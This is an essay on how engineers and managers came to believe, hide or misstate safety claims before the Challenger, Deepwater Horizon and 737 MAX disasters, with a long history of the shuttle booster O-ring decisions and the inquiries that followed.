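# Sincerely believed safety claims before the Challenger, Deepwater Horizon and 737 MAX disasters

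## Three disasters and what it means to believe a safety claim

Three disasters often come up in writing about how organizations misjudge danger: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Before each, engineers, managers or executives stated in writing that the system was safe enough to use. Their statements were wrong, and commissions, courts and scholars have since argued about whether the people who made them knew it.

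Whether people believed their own safety claims affects how to prevent the next disaster. Penalties and disclosure rules work on people who hide what they know. They do much less to someone who has persuaded himself that a system is safe, because he thinks he has nothing to disclose. In that case, it helps to have a second person with the data and the power to refuse. Companies that build AI systems now publish safety statements too, and their readers face the same question.

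### The accidents

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off from Florida on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them, with a secondary ring behind each primary one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded in *The Cause of the Accident* that the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster had failed. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had advised against it because no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53 °F and they expected Challenger's to be below 30 °F. Their managers overruled them, and Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programmes, faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch. He wrote that cold might slow the primary ring but that, if it did, "the secondary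 seal will seat". The Los Angeles Times published this line in *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* about three weeks after the accident.

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased with its crew from Transocean. Cement at the bottom of the well had failed to hold back the gas, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, failed to shut the well. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well in July, according to the business-school teaching case *BP and the Deepwater Horizon Disaster of 2010* (Ingersoll, Locke and Reavis, 2011). BP's public assurances about safety were general. When Tony Hayward became chief executive in 2007, he pledged to "focus like a laser on safety issues". The assurance that mattered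 on the day was the judgement people on the rig made, hours before the explosion, that the cement had sealed the well.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The aircraft had entered service only in 2017. On both flights, software called MCAS, which Boeing had designed to push the nose down automatically in certain conditions, did so when it should not have. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had expected pilots to cope with any malfunction, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

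### Five states of mind

A safety claim is a dated statement by a named person or body that a system, or a decision about it, is safe enough. Kilminster's fax meets this definition, but Hayward's pledge barely does, because he promised an effort and didn't describe a particular rig or well. Nobody could therefore have shown the pledge to be false on the day he made it.

A speaker sincerely believes a safety claim if he holds it to be true when he makes it, whether or not the evidence justifies it. Concealment means knowingly withholding or misstating information that the listener needs to judge the claim. Sincere belief and concealment can coexist, though people tend to treat them as opposites. An official can be sure that a machine is safe and still hide a bad test result because he expects the regulator to make too much of it. Proof that someone hid a fact is therefore weaker evidence of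 insincerity than it seems.

In a hypothetical case, an inspector certifies that a steel road bridge is safe for 40-tonne lorries until the next inspection. Eight months later, a beam breaks under a lorry weighing well under 40 tonnes, so the claim was already false when she signed the certificate.

Her belief may have been justified even though it was false, because she had good evidence for it. She examined every beam, tested the welds by the standard method and found nothing, because the method cannot detect that kind of flaw.

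Or her belief was careless. It was raining, and she looked only at the beams she could see from the bank and copied the other entries from the last certificate. She didn't suspect trouble or particularly want to avoid finding it, and she would have been surprised to hear how little evidence she had for her confidence.

Self-deception means coming to believe a convenient claim by avoiding or discounting the evidence against it. Suppose the inspector did see a crack, a third of the way through a beam, and closing the bridge would have cut off a town. She remembered a laboratory test in which a similar beam had held with a much deeper crack, decided that she had a threefold margin, and did not order the scan that might have shown that she was wrong. She had come to believe the certificate by the time she signed it.

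The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, used nearly the same bridge example to explain what had gone wrong with the shuttle's seals. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Experiments had shown that a ring failed only when a cut went three times as deep, and officials called this a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman objected that engineers do not design beams to crack or O-rings to erode, so the damage meant that the design had failed and there was no safety factor at all. He thought the officials had fooled themselves.

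If the inspector were telling a half-truth, she would know that her calculation holds only if heavy lorries cross one at a time. She would leave this condition off the certificate because the council would close a lane if it read it. She might fully expect the bridge to stand, since two lorries seldom meet there, but she would still be concealing the condition from the council.

Or she lied. Her own measurements showed that the beam could not carry 40 tonnes, and she signed because the owner had promised her firm the next contract.

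An investigator of the collapse would find the same piece of paper in every case. The cases are also hard to separate, especially where self-deception is involved. A person who avoids a test for fear of its result must already suspect something, so the self-deceived inspector knew a little more than the careless one (psychologists have since run experiments on how people deceive themselves this way). Sincerity also doesn't settle blame. If the inspector became confident by suppressing a doubt, she had no right to that confidence, and most people would judge her more harshly than the colleague whose instrument failed.

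Real cases are harder to sort. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and BP asked a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to investigate. According to Ingersoll and colleagues, the panel found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks, was acceptable. But a fall in sprained backs was little evidence about the chance of an explosion. Managers who trusted the injury rate without questioning it were careless, while any who had a reason to doubt it and preferred it anyway had deceived themselves. The panel's phrase, "a false sense of confidence", describes both groups.

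### A person and a date

People in one company can be in all of these states at once, so the question of whether "the company" believed a certificate has several answers. A director who reads a properly signed certificate has a fair reason to believe it, while the colleague who countersigned it without opening the file was careless, and the person who removed an awkward test from the file did so deliberately.

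One person's belief in a safety claim can also change over time. The Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* documents four positions that Kilminster took in under three weeks. On 9 January 1986 he signed Thiokol's certificate that the boosters were ready to fly, and on 15 January he signed an endorsement of it. Neither document mentioned O-ring trouble. On the evening of 27 January, on a conference call with NASA, he declined to recommend a launch because his engineers had advised against it. Before midnight he had faxed a recommendation to launch. The commission judged that, in the January readiness reviews, neither Thiokol's managers nor NASA's booster managers considered the O-ring risk critical. That may well be right about 9 January, but it does not apply to the night of the 27th, when Kilminster had already spent two hours on the engineers' objections.

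It also matters when the dissenters held their views. According to the final readiness chart for the flight after the cold launch of January 1985, low temperature made hot gas more likely to leak past the rings, but the condition was acceptable. *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, from the Online Ethics Center, reproduces the chart's text. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against launching Challenger, testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly as long as the flights stayed within the range of earlier experience.

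More senior NASA managers were judging a different claim. William Lucas directed the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters. At five on the morning of the launch, he heard that some people at Thiokol had first advised against flying below 53 °F and that the matter had since been resolved, and he saw Kilminster's fax. He told the Presidential Commission that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, had heard of no objection. The statement "NASA believed that the launch was safe" therefore means very little unless it specifies who believed it and when.

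Investigators sometimes write this way too. The Presidential Commission wrote in *An Accident Rooted in History* that NASA and contractor managers first failed to recognize the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It also wrote that NASA "minimized" the joint problems in briefings and reports. People who minimize a problem have usually noticed it, while people who fail to recognize it believe that all is well. Both descriptions can be true, of different people or in different years.

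### Evidence of sincerity

The wording of a safety claim seldom shows what its author believed. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman gave two possible explanations for the managers' figure and did not choose between them. They may have wanted to reassure the government and secure funding, or they may have "sincerely believed it to be true". To choose, an investigator needs evidence from outside the claim, and every kind of such evidence has a weakness.

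Private messages written before a disaster are valuable evidence of what people believed, because the writers did not yet know the outcome. On the night before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly wrote in his notebook, "I sincerely hope that this launch does not result in a catastrophe," an entry he reproduces in *Telecon Meeting*. The entry is evidence about Boisjoly, but it reveals almost nothing about what Kilminster thought. Private remarks are also easy to misread out of context. Four months after his pledge on safety, Hayward told BP's American staff, "Assurance is killing us," which looks hypocritical beside the pledge. According to Ingersoll and colleagues, he meant that too many people were making too many decisions and that this had made BP overcautious. He could have believed that, perhaps wrongly, and still wanted fewer accidents.

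Silence towards someone entitled to know looks worse. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night and warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the long argument about O-rings that had ended a quarter of an hour before. He told the Presidential Commission that the weather in the recovery area breached an advisory launch criterion, that no criterion covered the temperature of the joints, and that he thought his own level had resolved the O-ring question. Aldrich, who had good reason to be angry, concluded that the Marshall managers had not thought the concern serious enough to pass on. Mulloy's omission could therefore mean that he thought the argument trivial, not that he was ashamed of it.

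The inference is stronger when the missing fact contradicts an assumption the listener relies on. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten, and he described the condition as "catastrophic". Boeing withheld that result from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which cited the episode as an example of a "culture of concealment". That finding is about Boeing as a company, and people within it knew different things. The test pilot knew the result, but an executive who vouched for the aircraft without ever seeing the result was not concealing it.

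Willingness to bear the risk is harder to fake. Seven BP employees were aboard the Deepwater Horizon, and the people who judged the well to be sealed were on the rig above it. It is hard to imagine they thought it was about to blow out. But their presence cannot show whether their belief was justified, careless or self-deceived, and most safety claims come from people who will not be near the machine. People can also accept a risk knowingly. Astronauts fly despite the danger, and Feynman wrote that they, like test pilots, should know the odds they face.

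Signing a launch recommendation puts a career at risk, if not a life. The Los Angeles Times reported that Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign. He also told NASA's managers that he would not want to be the one explaining to a board of inquiry why he had let the motor fly outside its tested range. Kilminster did sign, which is some evidence that he believed the launch was safe. But he was off the line in Utah when McDonald gave his warning in Florida, so his signature doesn't prove that he had considered the same prospect and felt safe.

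How people react to contrary data can reveal a lot about how they formed a belief. On the conference call, NASA's managers questioned Thiokol's advice against launching at length. Boisjoly recalled that when Thiokol reversed itself, they accepted the new advice without a single probing question. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified that his side had slid into trying to prove that the motor would fail, when it normally had to prove that the motor was ready. Questioning only the unwelcome advice is typical of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion one wants. But a liar would do the same, and so, up to a point, would an honest sceptic. NASA's managers had real grounds for doubt, since hot gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75 °F, and Boisjoly said he could not quantify his concern when they asked him to.

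That leaves testimony given after the event, which is plentiful but comes from people with reputations and lawsuits to think about. Even honest witnesses are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it has happened. When the chairman asked Mulloy whom he had told about the O-ring concerns, he replied, "Everyone, sir," and pointed to the record of the readiness reviews. The Presidential Commission found nothing about O-rings in the reviews for Challenger's last flight. Aldrich, however, had found references to O-ring erosion in the papers for some earlier flights, so Mulloy may have been stretching a partial truth or misremembering. Two other Marshall managers, Judson Lovingood and Stanley Reinartz, may both have been honest in giving different accounts of a call they were on early in the evening before the launch. Lovingood understood Thiokol to be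 recommending a delay, while Reinartz understood it to be raising questions that needed looking into.

Boisjoly did accuse someone of lying, but only about one line of Kilminster's fax. He called the line that introduced the points about cold rubber as an engineering assessment "actually a lie". He accepted the points themselves, having argued that cold would harden the rings. He objected that nobody had made an engineering assessment during the managers' private discussion, and that the engineers who had made one earlier still opposed the launch. If he was right, Kilminster misstated who agreed with him, which Lucas needed to know when he read the fax at five in the morning. But Boisjoly had lost the argument that night and wrote after seven people had died. Kilminster and the three executives who voted with him were all engineers, as the Los Angeles Times noted, and Kilminster may have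 thought that their judgement counted as an engineering assessment.

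## 1977–1986: How shuttle managers came to accept damaged O-rings

On the night before Challenger's launch, both sides of the argument about cold relied on figures that engineers had been collecting since 1977, such as how deeply hot gas had burned into an O-ring and how much of an O-ring could be missing before it leaked. Several times in those nine years, people at NASA or Morton Thiokol got an unexpected result and wrote down a reason to keep flying. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident collected most of those reasons, which show what the managers had to believe at each stage.

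### A joint that opened

Where two of a booster's steel segments met, the rim of one slid into a slot around the rim of the other, and two rubber O-rings set in grooves pressed against the metal to close the remaining gap. Putty between the segments kept the flame off the O-rings. Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with a very good record and a single O-ring in each joint. It added the second ring as a backup, with a small port between the two so that technicians could pump in gas to check for leaks. NASA's selection officials praised this feature when they chose Thiokol in 1973, though cost mattered most to them.

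Thiokol expected no hot gas to touch either ring. When the motor lit, pressure would push the primary ring across its groove and squeeze it into the gap, and if that ring failed, the pressure would do the same to the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who took over the booster project in November 1982, told the Presidential Commission in February 1986 that the primary ring crossed its groove within 50 to 60 milliseconds. For about the first 170 milliseconds the metal hardly moved, so either ring could seal. After that, rising pressure bent the joint and widened the gap, and a ring that had not yet sealed might not seal at all.

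Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the gap in the joint. In 1977 its engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the two rims bent away from each other, opening the joint at the primary ring by as much as 0.052 inch. Thiokol's engineers reported the result to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, but they did not believe the movement would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it.

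Engineers at Marshall took it more seriously. In October 1977 Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended reshaping the rim. He drafted two memos that John Miller, chief of the motor branch, signed and sent to Glenn Eudy, the chief engineer for the motor. In the first, in January 1978, they called shims to tighten the joint "mandatory" to prevent a catastrophic leak. In the second, a year later, they reported that the bending could lift the secondary ring completely clear of the metal, and described Thiokol's position as "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply from Eudy, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo. It is unclear why Eudy did not reply, since he had written in 1977 that he would rather correct the design. He also went with Ray in 1979 to visit an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff said that the gap was larger than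 any in their experience and that NASA should consider a different kind of seal.

NASA fitted thicker shims and larger rings. When a certification committee asked in 1980 for more tests, including one with a ring removed, programme staff replied that existing tests had verified the joint sufficiently. That November NASA classed the joint as criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In the same document, NASA wrote that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor had passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in 1986, said after reading this text following the accident that he would have classed the joint as criticality 1, the category for parts with no backup.

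In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring could not be relied on and removed the R, for "redundant", from the joint's criticality rating. Ray had won the argument after five years, but very little changed. Shuttle rules required a backup, but NASA headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, said that people in the programme considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

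The written justification for continuing to fly was that one ring was enough, as on the Titan, and that the motor had passed its tests. But Mulloy, his predecessor George Hardy and Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, all believed that the second ring worked as a backup except when the manufacturing tolerances added up badly. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme when the waiver went through, shared this understanding. Neither the waiver nor the official list of critical parts includes that qualification, and several documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for keeping the design, told investigators that he had been "hoping for 1R". This suggests that the managers sincerely believed the second ring was a working backup, and that a formal finding against it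 had barely changed that belief.

### Erosion gets a limit

The first O-ring damage in flight came in November 1981, on the second shuttle mission. Hot gas had burned 0.053 inch into the primary ring of a field joint, the kind that crews assembled at the launch site. This remained the deepest primary-ring erosion found in a field joint on any recovered booster. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty, which focused a jet of gas on one spot, and it began testing new putty. Marshall didn't enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at NASA's top-level readiness review for the next flight.

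After the tenth flight, which NASA numbered 41-B, in February 1984, erosion had an official limit of 0.090 inch, up from nothing a little over two years earlier. On that flight, gas had eroded one ring in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle met the case. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could burn no deeper than 0.090 inch, because it would stop once gas had filled the small space in front of the ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had held against 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Marshall concluded in its tracking report that the damage was no constraint on future launches, and in March officials at the top-level review approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur.

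Several people at Marshall and its contractors doubted the argument. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, wrote to Hardy that Thiokol had not supplied data to justify its confidence in an eroded ring. George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, told Mulloy that the Titan had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure and that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a review in April 1984. Thiokol sent a plan the next month, and the final answer came 15 months later.

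The leak check made the erosion more common. To be sure that putty was not hiding a faulty ring, NASA raised the test pressure on field joints from 50 psi to 200 psi, and the higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. Only one field joint had shown damage on the first nine flights, but after the change more than half of the missions had some. Thiokol and Marshall both knew of the connection and kept the higher pressure because a ring that had never been properly checked seemed more dangerous. The decision was defensible, but it made erosion an ordinary finding. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this kind of gradual acceptance "normalization of deviance".

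### The safety factor

Mulloy told the Presidential Commission in May 1986 that the margin had been wide. He said a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch of erosion, while the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inch, a factor of two and a half. Mulloy agreed when Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, pointed out that the readiness reviews had instead compared a predicted worst case of 0.090 inch with a successful test at 0.095 inch, a margin of about 5 per cent.

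Feynman's objection that a ring never meant to erode has no safety factor applied even to the larger factor. The 0.053 inch of erosion was only the worst result so far, and the next flight could exceed it. Dividing 0.125 by 0.053 showed how much deeper the erosion could get before a ring leaked in a test, but it did not predict the erosion on later flights.

Mulloy replied that 0.090 inch was a physical limit on erosion, so his confidence did not rest on the flight record alone. Feynman then told him that the formula behind the limit followed the average of scattered data, and that individual results had been up to twice as high. Mulloy said he had not known that. An error of that size would have put the limit at 0.180 inch, deeper than the erosion in any test he cited. The calculation also assumed that the primary ring would seal, but one failed to seal in the spring of 1985.

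### Cold rubber and a burned backup

On 24 January 1985 NASA launched flight 51-C with its O-rings at 53 °F, the coldest yet. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effects of heat. Boisjoly, who inspected the joints, found the grease between the rings "jet black" over more than 100 degrees of arc. Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a recap of every case of erosion, which suggests he was not trying to avoid the subject. Thiokol's analysis ran to 18 pages and included a warning about low temperature. The version presented at the top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature. It called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although Marshall had stopped classifying the joint as redundant more than two years before.

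Thiokol then tested how well cold rubber sprang back. Its engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and drew the plates apart at roughly the speed at which a booster case expanded. At 100 °F the ring kept contact. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. Thiokol wrote up the result in June 1985 and reported it to Marshall in August.

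On 25 June, engineers in Utah opened a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had stopped the gas but eroded by 0.032 inch. Mulloy called this a "new and significant event" that his team did not understand. In July he placed a launch constraint on the problem, a formal flag that someone had to clear before each flight.

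He and Thiokol soon had an explanation. Technicians had checked that joint at only 100 psi, and at that pressure the putty could have hidden a ring that could not seal. A check at 200 psi would catch such a ring. Thiokol also extended its calculation and found that, even if a primary ring failed, the secondary would lose at most 0.075 inch, while rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inch gone. So managers moved the limit again, from accepting up to 0.090 inch of damage to the primary ring in 1984 to accepting up to 0.075 inch of damage to the secondary after the primary had failed.

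Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had put no constraint on the field joints, since confidence in them rested on the same analysis that had just failed for the nozzle. He said he hadn't really thought about it, then reasoned that the field joints had already been getting the 200 psi check. When Keel pressed him, he insisted that the 0.090 figure was "absolutely correct" for a ring that sealed, and a moment later he took back "absolutely". He sounds like someone defending a calculation he trusted, but he had kept it by deciding that the result that contradicted it belonged to a different case.

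### The constraint and its six waivers

Under Marshall's rule, set out in a 1980 memo, a problem stayed a constraint until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser practice, in which his team looked at the latest damage before each flight and checked whether it was within "our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. This allowed erosion to return on every flight as long as it was no worse than before, although under the memo more erosion would have been a reason to stop.

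Mulloy waived the constraint for the next six flights, 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. Erosion recurred on four of them, and a fifth came back with signs of heat on a ring. Marshall's tracking system contains the constraint and the reasons for lifting it. But his superiors Aldrich and Moore did not know of either, and the commission found no mention of them in any readiness briefing. The top-level review in July had included an analysis of the 51-B ring, but it left out that the damage far exceeded the latest predicted maximum, by then 0.070 inch.

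The constraint then stopped showing as open because of a change in the paperwork. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer on the team still looking for a fix, drew up 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem. When the chairman asked why he had proposed this with the work unfinished, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, who would argue against the launch seven weeks later, signed the letter to NASA, which said that a full solution was some time away. Mulloy testified that he had refused to drop the problem and that Marshall's quality staff had marked it closed by mistake. Their entry is dated 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy also said that he would have acted no differently on the night of the 27th if the constraint had still been showing as open.

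### Warnings from inside Thiokol

Boisjoly drew a different lesson from the 51-B ring. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying without fear of failure while it studied the problem. If a primary ring in a field joint failed as the nozzle ring had, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not keep up as the joint opened. He warned that the result would be loss of life. The Online Ethics Center's copy of the memo shows that J. R. Kapp, the manager of applied mechanics, noted his agreement at the foot. In an account published by the Center, Boisjoly says that his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that very few people saw it until he read it to the commission.

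The memo asked for a full-time team and did not ask NASA to stop flying. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that he was still content to fly within the range of earlier flights because bench tests had shown that the secondary ring could keep contact during the first 170 milliseconds. This was his "comfort basis". In the summer of 1985, Boisjoly, the most worried engineer at Thiokol, and the NASA manager who kept lifting the constraint both thought the shuttle could fly, and both were counting on the secondary ring.

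Thiokol's team first met on 15 August. Four days later, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters and listed every earlier case of erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and concluded that it was safe to continue flying if each joint passed its checks.

The team got little help. Bob Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began his report of 1 October with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work while other departments resisted it. Boisjoly wrote three days later that even NASA thought someone was blocking the team. By December Ebeling believed Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, and he told the other team members so. When a commissioner later asked whether he had voiced the concern more widely, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right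 people."

### The launch schedule

Repairing the joint would have taken time, and NASA had promised many flights. According to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, NASA originally planned up to 60 shuttle launches a year. In 1985 it flew nine and was projecting 24 a year by 1990. It scheduled 15 for 1986, which the Presidential Commission thought it could not have achieved. NASA's two crew-training simulators could support at most 12 to 15 flights a year. At the launch site, overtime had reached almost 28 per cent in some departments, and many contract staff were working 72 hours a week or more. After the accident, an assessment from the National Academies Press estimated that NASA could sustain eight to ten flights a year with its three remaining orbiters.

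These numbers show how serious the consequences of an unwelcome judgement about the O-rings would have been, though they do not show that anyone shaded a judgement. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, wrote in August 1985 that several long-term fixes looked good but that some would take years. A manager who decided that the joint was unsafe would have had to ground the fleet or fly it against his own judgement, whereas he could carry on if he decided that the damage was within limits. He could have come to prefer the second conclusion without being ordered to, and perhaps without noticing. Thiokol also had a commercial worry, since Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor if the company did not solve the problem soon.

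### The teleconference

Marshall was the first to ask about the cold. Early in the afternoon of 27 January, after crosswinds had stopped that day's launch, Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor under Mulloy, asked a Thiokol manager whether the forecast worried the company. The question reached Ebeling in Utah, and he called Boisjoly and other engineers together. They were adamant that the forecast temperature was far below anything they had tested or flown. McDonald, at the launch site in Florida, told Ebeling to involve Lund and to make sure this was an engineering decision, not a programme-management one.

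At about 8.45 that evening Thiokol's people in Utah joined a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly began with an unchanged chart from the August briefing. He then argued that cold would slow the sealing of the joint, because the rubber would be harder and the grease around it thicker. He compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring moved too slowly, it would not have sealed within the first 170 milliseconds, after which the joint would be opening and the secondary ring might no longer work. Lund closed with Thiokol's recommendation to launch only if the O-rings were at 53 °F or warmer.

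Mulloy returned to the 1982 rationale that the joint could fly on one ring, and said nothing in Thiokol's data changed that. He had some evidence for this. The joint squeezed each ring by 0.038 to 0.040 inch, and shrinkage at 20 °F would reduce that by only 0.003 inch, leaving it well above the 0.020-inch minimum. In two tests at 30 °F, a ring had sealed against cold gas. Someone on the call also raised the 75 °F flight on which soot had passed a ring, and Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered a wider arc.

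The evidence for launching was incomplete, though. The squeeze was measured on a joint at rest, but Boisjoly was worried about how fast a ring could move. The tests at 30 °F had used a full-size ring and groove in a small rig, which Mulloy conceded to Ride was not an actual joint. The plate tests, which came closer to measuring what worried Boisjoly, had gone badly at 50 °F. Both sides also looked for a pattern only among the flights with damage, leaving out the undamaged flights that later analyses of temperature would depend on.

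The 53 °F limit was also Marshall's own rule, applied to temperature. For six months Mulloy had waived the constraint because the damage stayed within experience. When Thiokol's engineers said that the launch would be outside experience, Marshall's managers wanted proof that this mattered. At the May hearing, Wear first maintained that the previous year's cold flight had put such conditions inside his "data base". The chairman objected to the slick phrase and said that NASA had never had data of this kind for Challenger's last flight, and Wear agreed.

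Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. He later testified that he had been appalled by Thiokol's reading of some of the data. Kilminster, asked for his own view, declined to recommend a launch. At some point that evening, Mulloy reportedly asked when Thiokol wanted him to launch, "next April?" He told the commission that he might have used some of those words. He explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that a 53 °F minimum might keep the shuttle on the ground until spring. He doubted that anyone outside Florida had heard him. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in Utah, told investigators that the Marshall managers' remarks had made little difference to him and had probably affected the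 engineers more.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the private discussion lasted about thirty. Mason began by saying they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the executives and sketched the joint on a pad, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and gave up too. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four executives made the decision among themselves.

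According to Mason, their technical reason was that rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inch cut out of them, which had not come across earlier in the discussion. They reasoned that a slow ring might let some gas by and lose some rubber, but could lose three times as much as in the previous worst case and still seal. If it did not, the secondary ring would be in position. The factor of three is doubtful, since 0.125 inch is only about 2.4 times the 0.053 inch lost in 1981. The tests had also measured only how much rubber a ring could lose, and the engineers were worried about how quickly cold rubber would move. Mason and Lund remembered a calm review of the facts that came down to a judgement call. By then Lund had slipped into looking for proof that the motor would fail, which the engineers did not have.

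While the line was on mute, McDonald kept arguing in Florida. Mulloy told him that the motor's lower limit of 40 °F applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55 °F. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool in several hours, whatever the weather. He testified that he could see why NASA might question the 53 °F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40 °F.

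Just before the break, McDonald had asked his colleagues in Utah to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal, and Hardy mistook this for support for launching. At about eleven o'clock Kilminster came back on the line and read out the recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly believed that managers had the right to decide once they had heard him, and he left the room "feeling badly defeated". Mulloy testified that he did not know what had happened during the break. Wear, who had heard the engineers object and then heard their company recommend a launch, concluded that "some engineering people must have changed their minds". Boisjoly had not changed his mind, and he testified that nobody had polled him.

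## 1986: What the Challenger inquiries said managers knew

The Presidential Commission gave its report to President Reagan in June 1986. That October, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) took a different view of what NASA's managers had known. The committee blamed the same joint as the commission and had access to the commission's whole database, but it also held ten hearings of its own. It was not neutral, since it authorized NASA's funds, and it admitted that Congress had helped create the pressure to fly more often. In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman asked the narrower question of why managers thought the shuttle was a thousand times safer than their engineers did.

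### Who had been told

NASA's readiness reviews had four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol certified their hardware at Level IV, and project managers such as Mulloy reviewed it at Level III. Aldrich ran Level II from the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and Moore chaired the final review at Level I.

The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent O-ring trouble, Thiokol's first recommendation against launching or its engineers' continuing opposition. The chairman, William Rogers, asked Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said no. The Commission also judged that the Level III managers had not considered the erosion critical. It based this on their testimony and on letters from the time, in which they wrote that there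 was ample margin as long as each joint passed its leak check.

The House committee found that information about the O-ring erosion had been "presented to all levels of Shuttle management", and that the officials who had never heard of Mulloy's launch constraint did know about the erosion. By this account, Mulloy's claim that he had told everyone was closer to the truth than the commission allowed.

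Aldrich's search of his own files partly explains the disagreement. The papers for a 1984 review gave figures for the erosion and expressed limited concern. Those for a review in early 1985 referred back to the same figures. Later papers said only that there had been another instance and that it was not of concern. Marshall had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so it never sent Aldrich the separate report that each anomaly required. The people who told him the rings were eroding also assured him that it did not matter, and the two inquiries differed over whether that counted as informing him.

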